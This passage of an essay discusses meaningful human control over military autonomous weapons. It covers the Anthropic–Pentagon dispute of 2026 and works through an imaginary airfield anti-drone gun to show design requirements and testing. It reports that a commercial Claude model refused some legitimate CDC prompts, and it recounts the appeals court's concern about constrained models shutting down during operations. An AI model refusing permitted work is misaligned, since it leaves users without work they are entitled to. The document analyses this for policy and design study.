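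The formula also covers only mistakes. A machine that never misidentified a launcher would still need someone to tell it whether the army wanted launchers destroyed that week or left alone during a ceasefire. Better AI could give good advice on this, and a general might follow it nearly every time. Even so, the operational case for people setting the aims should last longer than the case for people approving each shot.

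### When lawful force is also effective

A common reply to worries that these aims conflict is that disciplined, lawful force also wins wars, and this has some merit. Enemy soldiers are more likely to surrender if they expect to survive it, and a weapon that cannot recognise surrender gives them a reason to fight on. Civilians who trust an army may tell it where the enemy has laid mines. In Afghanistan, Luke Condra and colleagues found in 2010 that insurgent attacks tended to increase in districts where NATO-led forces had killed civilians.

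The reply is strongest for long campaigns among people whose cooperation the army needs. It is weaker for long-range strikes on a country the attacker never intends to occupy. Even when restraint brings a military benefit, that benefit may come months later and go to another unit, while the officer who waits for a launcher to leave a block of flats bears the risk that day. Commanders may not consider these later benefits on their own, so they need rules that require them to.

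The reply also cannot replace the legal reasons for human control. An army that spared civilians only because doing so brought it an advantage would have no reason to continue once the advantage ended. Where lawful force is effective, an army has both a legal and an operational reason for the same control, but it must obey the law even when the operational reason no longer applies.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

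In 2026, several of these reasons came up publicly in a dispute between Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the US Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the background. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the department had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

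Anthropic's public case about weapons rested mainly on performance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that current models were too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would put American troops and civilians at risk. He offered to help make such weapons more reliable and conceded that they "may prove critical for our national defense". This case combines an operational reason with an ethical concern about results, and both would fade as the technology improved. Amodei added that, without proper oversight, the weapons could not be relied on to show the critical judgement of professional troops. This reads more naturally as another doubt about what the machines can do than as an argument about who ought to decide.

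Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) gives unreliability as the reason for the company's restriction on autonomous weapons and fundamental rights as the reason for its restriction on surveillance. Greater accuracy would not resolve the objection based on rights. The company did not argue that autonomous weapons were illegal, and it described both restrictions as exceptions to the lawful use of its model.

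Other material in the court's order makes this less clear. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Improvements in AI would not ease that fear, since a government that wanted to oppress its citizens would be more dangerous with weapons that worked perfectly. The company also told the court that giving up its restrictions would contradict its deeply held values. But in a January email to the department, Amodei said the company's proposals were based on its knowledge of how these particular models behave and fail.

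The department's reasons were also partly operational. Michael said on the "All-In" podcast, as SecurityWeek reported, that the military needed AI for missile defence and for lasers that could shoot down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. By his account, Anthropic offered exceptions for the hypersonic missile and for a drone swarm, but he could not predict every use for the next 20 years. Anthropic disputed parts of his version. If it did offer those exceptions, it was more likely worried about errors than opposed in principle to machines that fire by themselves.

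The department also cared about who had the final say. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Hegseth told Amodei that no company could dictate the terms of the Pentagon's operational decisions. In a post quoted by Common Dreams, he demanded access "for every LAWFUL purpose". That demand treats existing law as the only limit and leaves any further ethical commitment to the government. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) agreed that operational decisions belong to the military and said Anthropic's exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

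That distinction is useful but incomplete. A ban on a whole category rules out every operation in it, including some a commander might badly want. But a limit the commander knows about before signing the contract is very different from a supplier objecting in the middle of a battle. The department could also have bought its AI elsewhere, and Michael said Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted its terms.

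Instead, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism. It noted that the restrictions were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no access that would let it interfere with Claude once the department had deployed it. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. The outcomes differ partly because the statutes differ, as Anthropic (2026) had pointed out about the statutes in its appeal brief.

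A model can refuse a request without anyone at the company interfering. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that a commercial version of Claude rejected some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Such a refusal during a missile attack could be disastrous, so the appeals court's worry has some basis. Amodei's main objection to using the models in autonomous weapons was also about reliability. Both sides wanted AI that would behave predictably in battle, but Amodei concluded that people had to stay involved until it did, while Michael concluded that the military needed a supplier who would help it go further.

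Neither side objected to using Claude to plan military operations, which Amodei listed among its valuable uses. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Anthropic had questioned Claude's reported use in planning combat operations against Venezuela and Iran, but Amodei said the company had never objected to particular operations. Anthropic's two exceptions, as it described them, would not rule out using Claude to propose hundreds of targets for officers to approve in a few seconds each.

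## Building both kinds of control into a system

Suppose an air force wants a gun that shoots down attack drones before they reach a military airfield, and the edge of a town lies 2.5 kilometres to the east. A naval gun called Goalkeeper already does a similar job. According to van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, crews use its automatic mode only on open water against fast incoming missiles, where falling debris does less harm and targets are easy to identify. At the airfield, debris could land on houses, and air ambulances, hobbyists' drones and the air force's own aircraft also use the sky. Designers may therefore need to change how such a gun works before it is acceptable there.

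The airfield gun is imaginary, and its figures only illustrate the method. Its radar detects attack drones 4 kilometres away. The drones fly at 50 metres per second, and the gun has to hit them before they come within 1 kilometre. It fires about 200 shells at each drone, and each shell should burst after 2 kilometres so that it does not land intact.

### Three types of control measure

Boulanin and colleagues divide control measures into limits on the weapon, limits on its environment, and ways for people to interact with the weapon. Each type serves a different mix of aims.

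The most obvious limit on the gun is its target profile, which might cover only objects less than 4 metres across that are heading for the airfield. This serves all three aims, because few civilian aircraft fit the profile, nothing that fits it is likely to carry a person, and the gun wastes fewer shells. But a technical profile cannot guarantee lawful attacks by itself, as Boulanin and colleagues warn, since the same model of drone might carry a bomb or a farmer's camera.

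The system also needs to limit where the shells can go. If one shell in 500 fails to burst, the gun produces on average 0.4 unexploded shells for each drone it fires at, and these could fly on into the town. The designers can prevent this by locking the gun so that it can't fire in that direction. A town 2 kilometres wide and 2.5 kilometres away covers about 44 degrees of the gun's field of fire, so adding a margin of 10 degrees on each side makes a locked sector of about 64 degrees.

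The lock protects civilians but weakens the defence, since an enemy who learns about it will send drones in over the town. A second gun on the town side of the airfield could face away from the town and hit drones after they had passed overhead, but it would fire across the air force's own runway. The designers might do better to cover the sector with a jammer.

Limits on the environment include closing the airspace, warning local pilots and keeping the air force's own aircraft on the ground during an attack. These measures mainly help users comply with the law by keeping civilians away, but they also reduce false alarms and the risk to friendly aircraft. They are harder to apply in populated areas, such as the town in this example. Boulanin and colleagues add that such limits do not relieve users of the duty to judge whether an attack would be lawful.

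Only human-machine interaction gives someone a choice after an object has appeared. It therefore matters most to people who care about how the decision is made, and it also helps an officer call off an attack that has become unlawful. It can improve or worsen performance, because an operator may catch a mistake or react too late. Boulanin and colleagues think weapons aimed at people would probably need this kind of control in all circumstances, but that the other two types might be enough for weapons aimed at objects in a few narrow situations. Similarly, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, accept milder control for some defensive systems in limited environments. The airfield gun is defensive, but its environment would be hard to call limited because there is a town nearby.

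### Dividing the work

Van Diggelen and colleagues propose that people make every decision that affects human values, while machines may carry out decisions that people have already made. They admit that the boundary is unclear. A guided torpedo clearly carries out its crew's decision, but it is much less clear whether an unmanned boat does so when ordered to neutralise anything it classifies as a threat. They leave such cases to expert judgement.

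At the airfield, the gun's computer would search the sky, track objects, compare them with the profile, aim, and keep a record. An officer would set the profile, the permitted directions and the duration, and decide when to use automatic mode. The computer would refer any object more than 4 metres across to the officer, because people might be on board. Van Diggelen and colleagues include this arrangement among their "team design patterns", which are reusable ways of dividing work between people and machines. The machine only has to recognise morally sensitive cases, and a person decides what to do about them.

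The division also has to change with the size of the attack. A single drone takes 60 seconds to fly from 4 kilometres to 1 kilometre. If the gun needs 20 of those seconds to classify it, aim and fire, the officer has 40 seconds to decide. If twelve drones arrive together, the officer has just over three seconds for each, and approving every shot would give the officer only nominal control. It would be better for the gun to fire automatically within limits the officer had considered beforehand.

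Five patterns of control, in order of increasing complexity, appear in van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*:

1. One person controls the machine in real time, which requires an accurate picture of the situation.
2. Several people share real-time control and must also share what they know.
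3. People give the machine precise instructions in advance, so they need to foresee the situations it will meet.
4. People give the machine a goal and let it choose how to achieve it, so they must also understand how it turns goals into actions.
5. People and machines work as a team, which requires well-founded trust that builds up over time.

Van Diggelen and colleagues advise designers to choose a more complex pattern only for a compelling reason. They considered the fifth pattern not yet feasible, though AI has improved a great deal since they wrote. The airfield gun would use the first pattern for a single drone and the third for a mass attack. The fourth would be a mistake, because a gun instructed only to protect the airfield might calculate that firing over the town was the best way to do so.

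### From policy to requirements

Boardman and McNeish describe the lifecycle that NATO's HFM-330 group used as having six stages: policy and law, design and development, testing, training and planning, execution, and debrief. People may have to return to an earlier stage, for instance to redesign and retest a system already in the field. The toolkit from AutoPractices, a research project on human agency in military AI, has nine stages, including a separate one for procurement, and ends with a decision to review, reuse or retire the system.

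At the policy stage, the government might promise that a person will decide on every attack that could kill someone. Lawyers would add the duties to verify targets and spare civilians, and the air force would say how many drones it could accept getting through. A contractor cannot build a gun from these statements because they do not specify what the gun has to do.

To help with this step, the HFM-330 group drafted sample requirements for each of the six dimensions of control. The samples use "shall", which marks a binding obligation in engineering contracts. For example, a system shall provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, make a decision and act on it. Boardman and McNeish say each project must do its own analysis and replace the words in brackets with something measurable. They define a requirement as a statement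 that is unambiguous and testable or measurable, so the samples are not yet finished requirements.

The designers can set a missing value by working out what each aim needs and choosing the strictest value. For example, an operator might need five seconds to check that an object is not one of the air force's own aircraft, but 20 seconds to find out whether it is a civilian aircraft, because that might involve looking at flight plans and calling the air ambulance service. The operator therefore needs at least 20 seconds to comply with the law. For the system to perform well, the check can take no more than 40 seconds, because a drone will get through if it takes longer. A single design can satisfy both aims as long as the minimum is below the maximum. If it is not, the team has to change the radar, the gun or the operator's task, because lowering the minimum would leave the operator only nominally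 in control.

| Requirement | Illustrative threshold | Aim that sets the stricter value | How a tester would check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator shall have time to check an object before approving or refusing a shot | At least 20 seconds | Law (performance alone needs 5) | Fly drones at the airfield and time trained operators |
| The gun shall not fire towards the town unless an officer unlocks that direction | A locked sector of 64 degrees | Law (performance alone would leave every direction open) | Try to make the gun fire there, including with faulty sensor data |
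| The gun shall not fire automatically at an aircraft that could carry people | Fewer than 1 error in 1,000 aircraft | Ethics (the law could allow automatic fire at an enemy helicopter) | Replay recorded and simulated radar tracks |
| Operators shall know which mode the gun is in | Correct in 98 per cent of checks | Performance (the air force's own aircraft fly past most often) | Stop a simulated shift without warning and ask |
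| The officer shall be able to predict what the gun will do with the chosen settings | Correct in 45 of 50 situations | Law (in a mass attack, the main legal judgement comes beforehand) | Have officers write down predictions, then run the situations |

The requirement about crewed aircraft shows why designers should not merge law and ethics. The legal duty to verify targets protects the crew of an air ambulance, and the commander's self-interest protects the air force's own pilots. An enemy military helicopter is a lawful target, so the only reason to stop the gun from firing at it automatically is the government's promise. If the government withdrew the promise, the designers could drop the protection for enemy crews but would have to keep the other protections.

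The performance requirement for knowing the gun's mode is stricter because friendly pilots are usually the ones at risk. If the air force's aircraft take off 60 times a day and an air ambulance passes once a week, an operator who wrongly thinks the gun is waiting for approval is far more likely to kill a friendly pilot than someone in the ambulance. The American officer whose order led to the loss of the F-18 in 2003 seems to have made this kind of mistake.

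The officer can unlock firing toward the town because the law does not always forbid it. Suppose a drone is about to hit a transport aircraft with 80 people on board. An average of 0.4 unexploded shells in the town might not be excessive, especially if the residents are in shelters, but someone has to judge that at the time.

### What a test can show

A tester who sees no errors in *n* independent trials can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below *p* if

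(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, this requires about 3,000 trials without a mistake. The 98 per cent threshold on knowing the mode requires 149 correct answers in a row. If one answer is wrong, the testers need more trials.

Most of these 3,000 trials would have to use recorded or simulated data, with a few live flights past an unloaded gun, because flying helicopters past a loaded one is too dangerous. The trials also have to be varied, since replaying the same ten flights 300 times would reveal little about how the system would handle a different flight. No number of trials can show how it would respond to a disguise that the enemy has not invented yet.

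People are harder to test than software. Boulanin and colleagues recommend user trials before an armed force accepts a weapon, to check whether the human role works in practice as designers imagined. But operators in a two-hour trial know that drones are coming, while a real crew may wait for months, so the trial will probably make operators look more alert than they would be on an ordinary night. One remedy comes from airport security, where software sometimes adds a fake weapon to the X-ray of a real bag to see whether the screener notices. The air force could similarly add fake drones and fake air ambulances to ordinary shifts, provided the gun could not fire at them.

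Van Diggelen and colleagues (2023) suggest measuring three things. *Experienced control* is how in control people feel, which researchers can measure with questionnaires and interviews. *Moral ability* is whether people had the expertise, time and situational awareness to make the right decisions. *Values evaluation* means checking whether the team's behaviour matched people's moral values, for example by asking them afterwards whether its decisions were ethically appropriate.

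They tested part of this approach with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town alongside unarmed, dog-shaped robots. In the scenario, an explosion had wrecked a block of flats, and the soldiers had to find victims and look for possible attackers. Some soldiers thought control was important but did not want it to add to their workload, for instance by making them approve much of what the robots did. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. The researchers responded by adding requirements to limit communication and help soldiers keep track of the robots.

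A week later, the soldiers discussed the values at stake, such as privacy, safety, speed and care. They also noticed that the robot's camera, only 70 centimetres above the ground, could miss a victim whom a standing person would see.

This was a way to find design problems early with few resources, but it was weak evidence of how much control the soldiers had. The sample of eight was small, and people can feel in control without being so. The Patriot crews trusted their system until it shot down friendly aircraft. People asked afterwards also tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. An officer who fired at an unidentified drone will probably feel better about the decision if the drone was carrying a bomb.

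### Design and judgement on the night

Once the gun has passed its tests, the air force trains crews in what the gun can and cannot do, and officers plan how to use it. Boulanin and colleagues show how one control measure can apply at every stage. The engineers make it possible to limit where and for how long the gun fires, the planners choose the limits, and the crew watches for changes that make those limits wrong.

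Umbrello (2021) puts more weight on the engineers' part. In *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, he argues that debates about "fully" autonomous weapons ignore both military planning and the requirements that govern how engineers design weapons, and that full autonomy is no longer a problem once we take both into account. Boardman and McNeish report that he considers control over design more stringent than control during use. An operator who can intervene may not understand why the system is behaving as it is, so having an operator there is not necessarily enough.

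In a mass attack, the locked sector will prevent far more harm to the town than an officer with three seconds per drone. The lock also works when the officer is tired, frightened or badly informed.

But Boulanin and colleagues insist that involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use. In the airfield example, the engineers cannot know that the town will hold a football match next Saturday in a field outside the locked sector, but the officer on duty can find out and either extend the sector or stop using automatic mode. In addition, the legal duty to take precautions falls on those who plan or decide on an attack, and an engineer who finished work two years earlier has usually done neither.

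The designers could, and probably should, connect the gun to the town's calendar of events to give the officer better information, but somebody would still have to decide whether protecting two parked fighters was worth the danger to a crowd. Design determines which choices the officer can make and how easy they are to make well, but designers cannot settle every case in advance. Umbrello's theory is compatible with this point because it combines control over design with control over operations. His argument is best read as a warning not to rely on the operator alone.

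Even a careful plan can go wrong during execution. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a drone instructed to photograph a village from low altitude without flying over its sacred buildings. If it meets an unexpected funeral procession, its instructions do not cover the situation, and people may have lost control even though the drone is doing exactly what they told it to do. The airfield gun needs a rule for such surprises, for example to cease automatic fire and alert the officer when it detects something unlike anything in its tests. An enemy could exploit that rule by sending odd-looking objects, so the air force would have to decide how often it could accept the gun stopping.

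### Debrief and reassessment

After each operation, the HFM-330 lifecycle calls for a debrief on both how well the technology worked and how people used it. At the airfield, the record might show that officers approved all 38 objects the gun referred to them, after an average of four seconds each. Even if all 38 were enemy drones, four seconds is much less than the 20 the designers thought a proper check would take, so investigators should ask what the officers were checking. Boardman and McNeish also want a way for staff to report ethical concerns, misuse and loss of control, which matters because a record of shots fired cannot show that an officer felt unable to refuse.

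The gun can also stop meeting a requirement without being changed. Suppose the enemy introduces drones that fly at 100 metres per second, covering the distance from 4 kilometres to 1 kilometre in 30 seconds. After the gun has used its 20 seconds, the officer has only 10 seconds left. That is down from 40 and is half the legal minimum. Placing a radar far enough forward to detect the drones at 5 kilometres would give the officer the required 20 seconds. Until the air force could do that, it would have to rely on limits set in advance, or stop using the gun where those limits were not enough.

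Boardman and McNeish consider fast reassessment during an operation necessary but difficult. Agreeing beforehand on what should trigger it could make it easier. For the airfield gun, the triggers might include faster drones, retrained software, a connection to another system, and a change in who lives or gathers under the lines of fire. If refugees put up tents west of the runway, the legal limits must change that day. If the air force moves its aircraft to another base, the military value of firing falls, so a risk to civilians that was once acceptable may become excessive.

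### When several systems interact

People can control each system well and still lose control of the systems in combination. Boardman and McNeish list this among the most important problems for further research, because interactions between several AI systems and their human users can produce unexpected behaviour.

Suppose the air force installs a jammer to cover the locked sector. In tests, the jammer works: attack drones lose satellite navigation and miss the airfield. One afternoon it also affects a farmer's camera drone to the north, which can no longer hold its position and drifts on the wind towards the runway. As a small object heading for the airfield, the drone matches the gun's target profile, so the gun destroys it. Both systems worked as they had in testing, but the jammer's crew could not see the gun's target profile, and the gun's crew did not know why the drone was moving.

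The mistake destroyed a civilian drone and used up 200 shells, but the same pattern could do much more harm. If the jammer stopped friendly drones from identifying themselves, the gun might begin shooting down the air force's own patrols. A requirement on either machine alone would not prevent this. The designers would need a joint requirement, for example that the gun shall not fire automatically at a drone that changed course after the jammer came on. That would protect the farmer's drone, but the gun would also hold its fire against an attack drone that was still dangerous after the jammer knocked it off course. The air force would have to test the two systems together to find out how often the rule protected harmless drones and how often it spared dangerous ones.

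Connections between people can also fail. If two guns refer the same helicopter to two officers, each officer may assume the other is calling the air ambulance service. Boulanin and colleagues warn that dividing control among several people can dilute it. The air force should therefore name one person responsible for each check, even if others can also stop the gun.

### The HFM-330 report

NATO released the HFM-330 group's final report, dated December 2025, on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The group found no universal solution and concluded that human control needs continuous attention throughout a system's life. Nordic Defence Sector reports that the group recommends a human-centred design process that involves stakeholders from early on.

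The NATO STO report describes control by whether people exercise it in real time or beforehand, whether one person or several exercise it, and whether it is direct or indirect. It also distinguishes planning and control algorithms from deep learning, generative AI and AI distributed across several systems. This matters to designers because some kinds of AI are easier to predict than others. The software that aims the airfield gun could be a conventional control program, while the software that recognises drones would probably use deep learning and need far more testing.

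The group also introduced a "holistic bow-tie model", which connects people and their machines with organisations, societies and the wider world. Several members had contributed to *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024), which set out such a model to help designers balance local and global perspectives. At the airfield, a designer working on the operator's screen might use it to remember that the number of staff, the government's promise and the town's emergency plans also affect control, but it does not specify how many seconds the operator needs.

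The group hopes that its 17 possible methods for securing control will form the basis for more research into practical solutions.

### What nobody can measure yet

Testers can measure how much time an operator has, whether the operator knows which mode the gun is in, and how often the software mistakes one object for another, but they cannot yet measure whether the operator has enough control overall. Van Diggelen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it remained unclear how to turn meaningful human control into requirements that engineers can implement and testers can verify. After the symposium at which Boardman and McNeish presented their paper, NATO STO concluded that researchers still had to develop robust ways to evaluate meaningful human control.

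Part of the difficulty is that strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another. An operator with 10 seconds and an excellent picture of the sky may make a better decision than one with 30 seconds and a poor picture. Separate minimums for each dimension would reject the first operator and might accept the second. A single score would avoid this, but nobody has a good basis for deciding how much information a second of decision time is worth.

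Researchers have studied awareness of the current situation for decades. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, they know far less about how well people foresee future situations, or how well people need to understand a system that pursues a goal. Both abilities matter most when people set limits in advance, which is how the airfield's officers would control the gun in a mass attack. The test in which officers predict what the gun will do can include only situations that the testers have thought of, so an officer could get all 50 right and still fail to foresee the farmer's drone.

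Testers also cannot easily tell whether an approval reflects real judgement. An officer who waits 20 seconds before pressing a button may have been thinking or just waiting. Testers can learn more by including some targets that the officer ought to refuse and counting the refusals. This works for legal and operational mistakes, where the testers know the right answer, but not for the freedom to spare a lawful target, because nobody can say how often an officer ought to show mercy.
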